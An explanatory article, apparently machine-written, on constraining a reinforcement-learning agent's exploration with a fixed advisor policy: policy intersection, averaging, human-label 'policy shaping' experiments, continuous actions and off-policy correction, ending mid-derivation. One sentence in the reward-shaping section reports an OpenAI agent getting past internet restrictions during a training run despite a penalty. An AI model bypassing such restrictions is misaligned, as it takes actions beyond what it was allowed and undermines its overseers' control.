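# Constraining a learning agent's exploration with a fixed advisor policy

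## Why exploration is risky and what a fixed advisor does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. At first it cannot tell harmless actions from ruinous ones, and if it controls a machine, some of its trials may damage the machine or hurt people nearby. One remedy is to add an advisor, a second decision rule that stays fixed throughout training and limits or biases what the agent tries. The agent still learns from the results, and may eventually do the task better than the advisor could.

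### The basic terms

At each time-step the agent observes a state (a description of its situation) and picks an action. The environment returns a reward (a single number) and the next state. One test case in *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) is a simulated robot on a square table. The robot's state is its position and the direction it faces, and its actions are to move forward a little, turn left or turn right. It earns 100 for plugging itself into a charging station in the middle of the table and loses 50 for falling off the edge. An episode is one attempt, which starts in a corner and ends when the robot docks, falls or reaches 2,000 steps.

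A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state, and the agent acts by drawing from those probabilities. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. Many algorithms learn an estimate of it, called the critic. Reward and Q-value can differ greatly. A robot five steps from the edge and driving straight at it has received no penalty yet, but the Q-value of driving on is already low. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) lists confusing reward with value first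 among practical pitfalls.

An agent gets no evidence about an action it never takes, so it has to explore by trying actions that do not currently look best. Each trial takes time the agent could have spent exploiting what it has already learned. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* presents this as a trade-off that any reinforcement-learning agent has to make. It also distinguishes on-policy from off-policy learning, a difference that matters a good deal once an advisor interferes with the choice of actions. On-policy learning assumes that the policy being trained chooses the actions, so it learns the value of that policy, including its exploratory moves. SARSA, a standard on-policy algorithm, updates its estimate for one action with the value of the action the agent takes next. Off-policy learning learns about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning, its standard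 example, updates with the value of the best-looking next action, even if the agent takes a different one.

### A ledge with three actions

In an invented example, a walking robot stands on a ledge and can walk slowly, walk fast or jump off. There is one state and an episode lasts for one action, so the return equals the reward.

| Action | Reward | Advisor's probability | Fresh learner's probability |
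|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 0.9 | 1/3 |
| fast | 3 | 0.1 | 1/3 |
| jump | -50 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last column is the learner policy, written $\pi_L$: the probabilities that training changes. Before any training it spreads its choices evenly. The advisor policy, $\pi_A$, is frozen, meaning that nothing updates it while the learner trains. Acting alone, the fresh learner can expect

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-50) \approx -15.3$$

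per attempt, and the advisor alone can expect

$$0.9(1) + 0.1(3) + 0(-50) = 1.2.$$

The advisor is safe but earns 1.8 less per attempt than always walking fast, which would earn 3. The learner could gain this difference. The advisor gives jumping a probability of zero, which makes it a barred action. Without the advisor, a learner that kept its even probabilities would have an 87% chance of jumping at least once in five attempts.

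### Harm during training

After a few falls, a learner left alone on the ledge estimates the value of jumping to be far below that of the other two actions, and its policy moves away from jumping. In time it settles on walking fast and earns 3 on every attempt. This final policy is a good one, but it doesn't show the falls that happened during training. In a simulator, those falls only use up some computing time, but on a physical robot, the first fall may break the robot and end data collection.

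In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for language models that learn from human judgments of their answers. Earlier methods weigh a harmlessness limit against helpfulness with a multiplier that adapts during training. While the multiplier adapts, the model can exceed the limit, even if the final model stays within it. Chen and colleagues therefore call exploration safe only if every policy that the algorithm runs to collect data stays within all the limits. This includes the slightly altered copies of the model that the algorithm runs only to find out which way to change the model's parameters.

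In the experiments, the proposed method stayed inside the limits throughout, while the adaptive-multiplier method crossed them repeatedly and came closer to the best attainable reward. The stricter standard therefore sacrifices some reward. It also limits only a policy's expected harmlessness, so a policy can meet it and still produce a harmful answer now and then.

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) measure how far the agent's return falls short of the best safe policy's in each training episode, and look for an algorithm that keeps the sum of these shortfalls small. They also require expected harm to stay within a fixed limit in every episode. A low return early in training only adds to the sum, but a single unsafe episode violates the safety requirement, however well the agent does later.

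A learner can't discover from its own experience that jumping is harmful until it has jumped, so the warning has to come from outside. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) sorts theoretical work on safe exploration by the assumption that supplies this warning. The simplest assumption is that the agent knows the exact safety constraint from the start, which may not be true in practice. Other work assumes the agent has a fallback action that is always safe. Chen and colleagues assume a starting policy that already meets every limit with some margin, such as a language model trained on example answers. An advisor is prior knowledge in the form of a complete rule for acting, which someone can write or train before the learner starts acting.

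### Where advisors come from and why they stay fixed

Almost any source can serve as an advisor, as Plisnier notes in the abstract of her doctoral thesis (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2023). The simplest is a controller that an engineer writes by hand. On the table, one short rule is enough: when the robot is too close to an edge and facing it, turn until it no longer faces the edge. This is a backup policy, an advisor that takes over in certain situations and is trusted to keep the system safe.

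A hand-written rule can still be unsafe. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an expert, made of a shortest-path planner and a simple steering controller, for a simulated field in which about a third of the cells are holes. The expert never reaches the goal, because its routes pass close to the edges of holes and it plans without accounting for random slips in the steering. Even so, learners that used this expert in two established ways, JSRL and Kickstarting, got further along the route than the expert did, though they too usually fell into a hole before the end. A poor advisor can evidently still point a learner in a useful direction, but somebody has to check separately whether it is safe.

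A policy trained on a similar task can also advise. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning in an Air Compressor Management* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2023) considers a manufacturer that may install the same model of air compressor at hundreds of customers, where each installation differs slightly. The researchers trained 16 policies in simulation, each on its own variant of tank and compressors, and then let frozen copies of them advise a learner on a variant that none of those advisors had trained on.

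A person can also be the advisor. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), one of the authors, who knew the full map, advised an agent that had to cross a 12-by-12 grid in which a fifth of the squares were holes. The advice went into the agent's own policy before exploration began, so training could overwrite it, which cannot happen to a frozen advisor.

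The remaining source is data from safe operation. Wendl and colleagues describe how to fit a model of the environment to this data and train a policy inside the model, penalizing the policy whenever it strays from situations the data covers. A simulator can replace the data if its designers can bound how far it departs from reality.

The main reason to freeze the advisor is that a person can inspect it before training. On the ledge, they can read three numbers, confirm that jump has probability zero, and rely on that throughout training. If the advisor were also learning, any update could raise that probability, so someone would have to check it after every update. An advisor that trains on the learner's experience can also drift with the learner and adopt its errors. In part of their 2019 work, Plisnier and colleagues used an advisor of this kind, a critic that learned from the same experience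 as the policy it advised. It sped up learning, as intended, but nobody could have certified its behaviour beforehand.

Freezing the advisor also preserves its mistakes, and the check holds only for the environment where it was done. In another of the 2019 experiments, a policy trained to cross one set of five rooms advised a learner in a second set, where two of the doors had moved. The frozen advisor's directions were wrong in parts of the second set, and the researchers had to weaken its advice so that the learner could override it. Wendl and colleagues explicitly assume the corresponding requirement, that their cautious policy stays within the cost budget under every model of the environment that is plausible before training starts. Their safety proof relies on this assumption and does not establish it.

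### Advice before the act, penalties after it

A more familiar way to discourage an action is to lower its reward. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, describes this method, called reward shaping, as a common approach to safe reinforcement learning. During training, however, the penalty comes only after the agent has acted, so one can only "complain a posteriori", as Plisnier and colleagues put it in 2019. Suppose the designer of the ledge raises the penalty for jumping from 50 to 500. The fresh learner's expected reward drops from about -15.3 to about -165.3, but the probability that it jumps on its first attempt is still one third. An advisor that can bar jumping reduces the probability of a jump to zero, even on the first attempt. In September 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses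 internet curbs*, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past internet restrictions even though, the company said, the reward signal already penalised the behaviour.

A large enough gain can also outweigh the penalty for harm. With the table task's rewards and no discounting, a route that docks nine times in ten and otherwise falls averages 85. A slower route that never falls but docks only eight times in ten averages 80. A learner that maximises reward will choose the first route, which is optimal under these rewards despite the falls.

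Treating a person's comments as rewards also requires deciding how many points each comment is worth. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) considers a person who watches an agent and comments "right" or "wrong". Griffith and colleagues tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the comparison methods, and the best value for reward shaping was 100 in a small version of Pac-Man and 1 in a small version of Frogger. Extra rewards can also change which policy is best, unless they take a special mathematical form that a person's occasional comments are unlikely to have. Griffith and colleagues instead treated each comment as evidence about which action is correct, and used that evidence to influence the agent's choice directly.

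Their labels still arrive after the action, however. Plisnier and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a policy built slowly from such feedback cannot prevent the early mistakes either. Shaping the agent's choice of action protects it on its first attempt only if the advisor is ready beforehand, which is another reason to complete and check the advisor before training.

Penalties can still be useful because they teach the learner to avoid an action, and the lesson can remain when the advisor is absent. A learner that an advisor has always kept from jumping, by contrast, has no experience of jumping. The table task used both a penalty of 50 for falling and a backup policy that turned the robot away from the edge.

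### The names "policy shaping" and "policy intersection"

Griffith and colleagues introduced the term "policy shaping" in 2013 for a method that multiplies the agent's action probabilities by those inferred from a person's comments. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but one reviewer called the name "a bit misleading" in a review the conference has published, because the person judges single actions rather than a whole policy.

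Plisnier and colleagues raised a different objection to the name "policy shaping" in their 2023 compressor paper. They argued that the name could fit many kinds of methods, while the 2013 formula is very specific. They renamed the formula "policy intersection", since multiplying two sets of probabilities keeps only the actions that both policies allow. (They mention that adding the two sets would give a "policy union", but they don't test it.) This leaves "policy shaping" as the name for the whole family of methods in which an outside policy alters the learner's choice when it acts.

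The name "policy shaping" is still used loosely. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), where the advisor is a model that processes images and text, it refers to a module that adds a term to the training objective. This term draws the learner towards the actions the model proposes, and it vanishes after a set number of interactions.

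## How the learner's and the advisor's choices are combined

Policy intersection combines the two policies by multiplication. In each state, the agent multiplies the learner's probability for each action by the advisor's probability for the same action, then divides every product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_L(a \mid s)\,\pi_A(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_b \pi_L(b \mid s)\,\pi_A(b \mid s)$$

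The result is the executed policy, from which the agent draws the action it actually takes.

On the ledge, the untrained learner gives slow, fast and jump a probability of 1/3 each, while the advisor gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.3, 0.033 and 0, which sum to 1/3. Dividing by that sum gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0, which is the advisor's policy. A learner that spreads its probability evenly has no influence on the result, so at the start of training the agent behaves just like its advisor.

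Suppose that after some training the learner's probabilities are 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The products are now 0.045, 0.09 and 0, which sum to 0.135, so the executed policy is 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The agent walks fast two times out of three and averages 2.33 per attempt. The advisor alone would average 1.2, and the learner alone only 0.25, because it still has a 5% chance of jumping.

The learner favours fast over slow by 18 to 1 and the advisor favours slow over fast by 9 to 1, so the executed policy favours fast by 18/9, or 2 to 1. If the learner favoured fast by less than 9 to 1, the agent would walk slowly most of the time. The agent never jumps, because the two policies' probabilities are multiplied and the advisor gives jumping a probability of zero.

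$Z$ is the probability that two actions match when one is drawn independently from each policy. Repeating the pair of draws until they match is equivalent to sampling from the executed policy. A low $Z$ is a sign that the two policies disagree. With the trained learner, $Z$ is about 1/7.

The formula requires both policies to choose from the same actions, but they can observe different things. In *Transfer Learning Across Simulated Robots With Different Sensors*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) first trained a small simulated robot to drive around a room using eight proximity sensors. They then froze that policy and used it to advise a second learner that saw only camera images. Both chose among the same five motor commands. They compared multiplying the policies when the robot acts, training the learner to imitate the advisor, and doing both. Multiplying alone worked best,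 closely followed by doing both, though these results are averages over only three runs.

### Averaging and overriding

An alternative is to average the two policies. An equal-weight average of the trained learner and the advisor gives 0.475, 0.5 and 0.025, so jumping becomes possible again. With a 2.5% chance per attempt, the agent has a 92% chance of jumping at least once in a hundred attempts. Averaging is much worse early in training, because with the fresh learner the agent jumps on its first attempt with probability 1/6.

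Averaging the two policies is equivalent to tossing a coin before each action to decide which one acts. The Actor-Advisor paper by Plisnier and colleagues describes a similar 2006 method by Fernández and Veloso, which at each step follows an older policy with a set probability and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best to the learner. Somebody has to choose that probability, whereas multiplying the policies needs no such setting. The balance in the product depends on how concentrated each policy is, so a badly mistaken advisor that puts nearly all its probability on one action will dominate until the learner becomes just as concentrated. Averaging keeps an action available even if the advisor has barred it by mistake.

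A stricter alternative is to override the learner with a directive, which gives one action a probability of 1 and every other action 0, so the agent takes that action whatever the learner's policy is. This is a special case of the product. If the advisor gives 1 to walking slowly, $Z$ equals the learner's probability of walking slowly, and the two cancel to leave 1. The backup policy on the table overrides the learner whenever it steps in. The rest of the time, it gives every action a 1, which leaves the learner's policy unchanged. These values don't sum to 1, but dividing by $Z$ normalizes the product.

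The same method can rule out a single action. On the ledge, advice of 1 for slow, 1 for fast and 0 for jumping rules out jumping but does not change the learner's ratio of slow to fast. The following table compares the rules for the trained learner.

| Rule | Slow | Fast | Jump | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Average with the advisor | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
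| Directive to walk slowly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Product with the advisor | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Product with advice 1, 1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 2.89 |

The last row is the best here because the learner has already learned that walking fast earns more reward. An untrained learner with the same advice would choose slow and fast equally often. Whether an advisor should do more than block dangerous actions therefore depends on how much its preferences among the other actions help an untrained learner, and on how wrong those preferences are later in training.

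### Multiplication as a way to combine evidence

There is also a theoretical argument for multiplying. Suppose exactly one action is best in a given state, and two separate bodies of information bear on which one it is: $D_L$, the learner's experience, and $D_A$, whatever the advisor's designer knew. *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011) derives the rule for such cases in order to distinguish stars from quasars with two models, one using an object's spectrum and the other its brightness. The same derivation applies if "action $a$ is best" replaces "the object is a quasar".

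Bayes' theorem says that the probability of a hypothesis, given some data, is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true:

$$P(a \mid D_L, D_A) \propto P(D_L, D_A \mid a)\,P(a)$$

If the two bodies of information are independent once one knows which action is best, the joint term splits in two:

$$P(D_L, D_A \mid a) = P(D_L \mid a)\,P(D_A \mid a)$$

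Applying Bayes' theorem in reverse, each of these factors is proportional to $P(a \mid D)/P(a)$. Substituting them gives

$$P(a \mid D_L, D_A) \propto \frac{P(a \mid D_L)\,P(a \mid D_A)}{P(a)}$$

If every action was equally likely beforehand to be the best, $P(a)$ is the same for all actions and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves the product formula, with $\pi_L(a)$ standing for $P(a \mid D_L)$ and $\pi_A(a)$ for $P(a \mid D_A)$. If some actions were more likely than others, both policies would already include that knowledge, and the formula would have to divide by $P(a)$ to avoid counting it twice.

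The independence condition requires that the learner's and the advisor's information be connected only through the best action. Once the best action is known, neither's information helps predict the other's. Bailer-Jones and Smith illustrate this kind of independence with two students who take different exams on the same morning. Both are rugby fans, and a late match the night before would lower both their grades. To somebody who doesn't know whether there was a match, one student's poor grade is evidence that the other did badly too. Once that person knows whether there was a match, the first grade doesn't help them predict the second.

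The derivation also assumes that the probability a policy gives an action is the probability that the action is best, which is often false. The ledge advisor walks slowly 90% of the time because its designer was cautious, so its 0.9 is wrong as an estimate of how likely walking slowly is to earn the most. Multiplying by the advisor's probabilities still removes the jump, but there is then no basis for claiming that the combined policy makes the best use of the available evidence.

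### Counting the same evidence twice

Independence is plausible before training, when the learner has no experience, but it fails once the learner has trained on actions that the advisor helped choose. On the ledge, the advisor leads the agent to walk slowly nine times out of ten at first, so most of the learner's early experience comes from walking slowly. If the learner comes to favour walking slowly partly for this reason, its probability for that action already reflects the advisor's preference, and multiplying the two probabilities counts that preference twice.

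Suppose the learner has come to assign the same probabilities as the advisor: 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The product raises the probability of walking slowly to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, although the learner has added no evidence. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains when such an increase is justified. Suppose several climate experts each give an event a probability of 0.9. The combined probability should exceed 0.9 if each expert has private evidence that raised the probability from a much lower starting point, but it should stay at 0.9 if they all relied on the same evidence.

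When two opinions rest on shared evidence, Dietrich and List support combining them with a geometric average. For two policies with equal weights, this means multiplying their probabilities for each action, taking the square root, and rescaling. Two identical policies then combine into the same policy. An action with zero probability in either policy keeps zero probability, so this rule would also bar the jump on the ledge. Its drawback is that neutral advice changes the learner's policy. Advice of all ones would flatten the trained learner's probabilities from 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 to 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16. Plisnier and colleagues point out in the Actor-Advisor paper that the plain product, with no square root, avoids this.

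Partway through training, the learner has seen real rewards, but the advisor influenced which ones, so neither rule fits exactly. The learner's policy isn't independent of the advisor's, which weakens the claim that their product gives each the right amount of influence. But any action the advisor gives zero probability still has zero probability in the product.

### Turning "right" and "wrong" into a policy

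In 2013, Griffith and colleagues used the product with this evidential interpretation, so they needed each policy to give the probability that an action is best. For the learner they used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a bell-shaped distribution for each Q-value instead of a single number. The program draws a value for every action from these distributions and repeats this many times. An action's probability in the learner's policy is the fraction of repetitions in which its value was the highest.

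The second policy came from a person's comments through a method they called Advise. For each action in each state, the program counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones, which gives a difference $\Delta$. It also needs the feedback consistency $C$, the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. If only one action per state is best, the feedback policy is

$$\pi_F(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_{s,j}}$$

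After rescaling, this is the same as giving each action a weight of $\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_{s,a}}$. For a teacher who is right 80% of the time, each extra "right" multiplies an action's weight by 4, and each extra "wrong" divides it by 4. If this teacher has labelled walking fast "right" twice and jumping "wrong" once, the weights for slow, fast and jump are 1, 16 and 1/4, and the feedback policy gives them probabilities of about 0.06, 0.93 and 0.01. At $C = 0.5$ the labels carry no information, so every weight is 1. As long as $C$ is below 1, no number of "wrong" labels can reduce an action's weight to exactly zero, so the advice is always soft.

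A NeurIPS reviewer objected, in comments the conference published, that counting labels in effect turns them back into values, which Griffith and colleagues claimed to avoid. The objection is partly right, since $\Delta$ is a score. But $C$ fixes how much each label counts, and $C$ is a property of the teacher that one can in principle measure, whereas reward shaping needs a number of points that also depends on the game.

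Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on a 5-by-5 Pac-Man grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and on a 4-by-4 Frogger grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning earned 500 points and losing cost 500. The teacher was a program that knew the best action in every state, which a person had labelled by hand, and the researchers could make it comment less often or make mistakes. They compared Advise with three other ways of using the labels:

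- *Action biasing* converts labels into points and adds them to an action's estimated value when the agent chooses.
- *Control sharing* lets the labels choose the action with some probability and leaves the choice to the learner otherwise.
- *Reward shaping* adds the points to the reward itself.

All four methods used the same underlying learner. The results below are scaled so that 0 is the total reward this learner collected over 300 episodes without a teacher, and 1 is the maximum possible total. Each cell gives the Pac-Man result first and the Frogger result second.

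| Teacher | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comments, always right | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.54 / 0.11 |
| Comments 10% of the time, always right | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |
| Comments half the time, right 80% | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.09 | -0.18 / 0.01 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Always comments, right 55% | -0.01 / 0.02 | -0.33 / 0.05 | -2.87 / -0.32 | -0.47 / 0.00 |

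Advise had the highest score in six of the eight comparisons, and with the teacher who was right 55% of the time it did little harm in either game. Control sharing did badly with that teacher because its switch depends on how recently labels have arrived, regardless of their accuracy. With a label after every action, the agent nearly always followed the labels, which were almost random. Griffith and colleagues add that, unlike the product, even a correctly set switch would use only one source of information at a time. Averaging has the same weakness on the ledge.

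The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because Advise was given the teacher's true consistency while the other methods kept settings that the researchers had tuned for a perfect teacher. The researchers also tested Advise with wrong estimates of consistency for a teacher who was right 80% of the time. An estimate of 55% made the labels nearly useless. An estimate of 100% sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse final policy, especially when labels are rare. A program that assumes a perfect teacher may never again try an action that the teacher labelled "wrong" by mistake.

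In a larger Frogger game with a 6-by-6 grid, four cars and 33,360 labelled states, Advise still learned faster than the unaided learner, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Their settings control how quickly the teacher's influence fades, and a larger game needs a slower fade. The product depends only on $C$, which stays the same when the game grows. However, Bayesian Q-learning becomes certain too quickly, so the researchers had to tune its exploration by hand in each game to keep it from overriding the teacher too early.

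### The same rule with human teachers

*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The experimenters had played these games, so every volunteer judged the same moves. The volunteers finished labeling before any agent began to learn, and the labels didn't change afterwards, so each volunteer's labels served as a fixed advisor.

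The learner was ordinary Q-learning, with each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where the constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours high values. The researchers assumed that every volunteer was right 70% of the time. They also judged each action separately, without assuming that only one was best:

$$P(a \text{ is good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

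With $C = 0.7$, one "right" label gives an action 0.7 and two give it about 0.84. An action without labels gets 0.5, so in a state where no action has labels, all actions get 0.5 and the learner acts as if it had no advisor.

Q-learning always mastered these small boards eventually, so Cederborg and colleagues scored each set of labels by the agent's average performance over 1,000 games of learning.

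| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do better than people. It was based on one policy that always won, and it labelled every departure from that policy "wrong", including moves that belonged to other winning routes. The volunteers accepted several ways of winning. This result counts against the 2013 feedback policy's assumption of a single best action. It also applies to any frozen advisor trained to follow one good route, which will discourage other routes that may be just as good.

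The volunteers stayed silent about 30% of the time, so the researchers also tested how the agent should interpret silence. Treating it as approval improved learning, even with feedback from volunteers who had been told that the agent would take silence as criticism. This may reflect how people teach, but it may also be because the experimenters' moves in the videos were better than random. Labelling all of those moves "good" worked much better than labelling them all "bad".

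Cederborg and colleagues also acknowledge that one teacher's labels are not independent of each other. A person who misjudges an action once is likely to misjudge it again. Five "wrong" labels from one mistaken person would lower the action's weight as much as five independent labels.

Both studies stored labels state by state, which doesn't work when the agent almost never sees the same state twice. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network on the labels to estimate which actions a teacher would approve of in new states. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives they tested when results were averaged over many settings.

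### Actions on a continuous scale

Combining the choices is harder when actions are continuous. In the compressor task, an action sets the speeds of three motors, and each speed can take any value within a range. The possible actions can't be listed one by one, and the probability of picking any exact value is zero. A policy therefore assigns each value a probability density, which measures how likely the policy is to pick something near that value compared with elsewhere.

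The 2023 solution by Plisnier and colleagues replaces the full list with a sample:

1. Draw a large number of actions from the learner's policy.
2. Look up the advisor's density at each of these actions.
3. Divide these densities by their sum, so that they become probabilities.
4. Draw one action with these probabilities and execute it.

For example, suppose the action is a single motor setting. The learner's distribution is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the advisor's is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. If the learner's draws are -1, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, normalizing the advisor's densities at those values gives selection probabilities of about 0.005, 0.27, 0.45, 0.27 and 0.005. The agent will almost certainly execute one of the three middle values. Because the draws come from the learner's distribution and are weighted by the advisor's density, with enough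 draws the executed action follows the product of the two densities. The procedure works for distributions of any shape, provided the program can draw from the learner's distribution and compute the advisor's density.

For two Gaussians the product has an exact formula, and the result is another Gaussian:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_L^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_A^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\left(\frac{\mu_L}{\sigma_L^2} + \frac{\mu_A}{\sigma_A^2}\right)$$

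In the example, the learner's term $1/\sigma_L^2$ is 1 and the advisor's is 4. Their sum is 5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the mean is $(0 + 4 \times 0.5)/5 = 0.4$. The executed action lies close to the advisor's mean because the advisor's distribution is narrower. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021) applies a related idea to robots, with a hand-written controller as the advisor. The controller and the learned policy each produce a distribution that expresses their uncertainty, and fusing the two distributions determines how much each controls the robot.

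When several advisors are available, the compressor method picks one at random at each step. This brings back some of the weakness of averaging, because if one of 16 advisors bars an action, the agent may still take it at any step where the method picks one of the other 15.

### Where the continuous version fails

A Gaussian advisor can't rule out any action, because its density is above zero everywhere. Suppose that any setting below -1 damages the motor. The advisor in the example, centred on 0.5, would pick such a setting about once in 740 steps on its own, but the learner can increase that risk. If training moves the learner to a distribution around -2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, the product has a mean of -1.5, and about 99% of the executed actions fall in the damaging range. In the ledge example, the advisor gives jumping zero probability, so the combined policy never jumps, however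 likely the learner is to choose it. To rule out actions in the same way, a continuous advisor must have zero density there, for example by being cut off at -1. This prevents damage only if the advisor's designer put the cut-off in the right place.

Multiplication can also produce an action that neither policy would choose. Suppose a vehicle is heading for an obstacle, and its actions range from -1 (steer left) through 0 (go straight) to +1 (steer right). The learner's policy is a Gaussian centred on -1 and the advisor's is a Gaussian centred on +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. Either policy alone would avoid the obstacle and almost never choose an action near 0. But their product is a Gaussian centred on 0, so the vehicle drives straight at the obstacle. The combined policy doesn't show that both policies considered this action unlikely, because rescaling turns even tiny products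 into probabilities that sum to one.

This happens because a Gaussian's density falls so steeply away from its centre that the product is higher halfway between the two centres than at either one. With three separate actions, if the learner's probabilities for left, straight and right were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the advisor's were 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the combined probabilities would be about 0.497, 0.005 and 0.497. Averaging the two Gaussian policies would also keep both peaks, and the vehicle would steer clearly left or right. The sampling procedure only partly avoids the problem. If a thousand actions are drawn from the learner's policy around -1, the advisor's weights are largest for the few furthest to the right, and the vehicle makes a weak left turn of around -0.4. A program could detect such conflicts by checking for a very small $Z$ before rescaling.

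The two policies may have no action in common. If the learner put all its probability on jumping, every product on the ledge would be zero, so $Z$ would be zero and the formula would be undefined. Dietrich and List exclude such cases by requiring every probability to be above zero. An advisor that must bar actions can't meet that requirement, but many learners' policies do. When the actions form a list, such a learner always shares at least one action with its advisor, as long as the advisor allows any.

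With sampling, the procedure can fail to find an allowed action even when the policies overlap. If the advisor allows only a region to which the learner gives 1% of its probability, a hundred draws will all miss that region about 37% of the time. The algorithm that Plisnier and colleagues printed then draws an action from the learner's policy without restriction. A safety advisor would therefore have no influence exactly when all of the learner's sampled actions were unacceptable. In a footnote, they say that either policy can be the fallback, depending on the problem. Their compressor experiment didn't depend on this choice for safety, because a separate backup policy ran all three motors at full speed for one step whenever the air pressure fell below 3 bars. If the advisor is meant to prevent harm, the sensible fallback is to draw from the advisor's own policy.

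## Learning from actions that another policy helped to choose

An advisor changes which actions the agent takes, and the learner then trains on the results. This causes the most problems for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the learner's action probabilities directly, because their update is valid only if the learner's own policy chose every action.

### Why the plain update fails

A policy-gradient learner typically gives each action a score, $z$, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

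$$\pi_L(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

After the agent takes action $a$ and collects a return $R$, the learner changes the score of every action $k$ by a small step size times

$$R\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_L(a)}{\partial z_k} = R\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=k] - \pi_L(k)\big)$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[a=k]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. Any positive return therefore raises the score of the action taken and lowers the rest, even if the action was mediocre. Over many attempts this evens out, because better actions get larger increases. If the actions come from $\pi_L$, the average change in the score of action $k$ is

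$$\pi_L(k)\,\big(R(k) - \bar R\big), \qquad \bar R = \sum_b \pi_L(b)\,R(b)$$

so a score rises only if its action earns more than the learner's average. On the ledge, the fresh learner averages -15.3. Its average changes are +5.4 for slow, +6.1 for fast and -11.6 for jump.

Now suppose that an advisor always forces the agent to walk slowly, and the update stays the same. Every attempt gets a reward of 1. The first attempt raises the score for slow by two thirds of the step size and lowers the other two scores by one third each. Later attempts move the scores in the same directions by smaller amounts, so the learner's probability of walking slowly climbs towards 1. This happens because the advisor forces the agent to walk slowly every time, even though walking fast would give three times the reward.

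Soft advice causes a similar error. If the actions come from the executed policy, the average change in the score of action $k$ becomes

$$\frac{\pi_L(k)}{Z}\Big(\pi_A(k)R(k) - \sum_b \pi_L(b)\,\pi_A(b)R(b)\Big)$$

Apart from the factor $1/Z$, this is the ordinary update for a different task, in which the reward for each action is $\pi_A(a)R(a)$ instead of $R(a)$. With the original advisor's probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the learner trains as if the rewards were 0.9 for slow, 0.3 for fast and 0 for jump. It settles on walking slowly, and would prefer walking fast only if $R(\text{fast})$ were greater than 9.

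The jump's apparent reward of 0 can cause a worse problem. Suppose every attempt also carried a penalty, so that slow earned -3 and fast -1. Jumping would then look like the only action without a penalty, and the plain update would shift the learner's probability towards it. The advisor would still block the jump, but without the advisor, the learner would be more dangerous than it was before training.

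### Reweighting the data

The textbook remedy for data from the wrong policy is importance weighting. The learner multiplies each update by the ratio of its own probability for the action to the probability with which the agent actually took it. With policy intersection, the learner's probability cancels:

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_L(a)}{\pi(a)} = \frac{\pi_L(a)\,Z}{\pi_L(a)\,\pi_A(a)} = \frac{Z}{\pi_A(a)}$$

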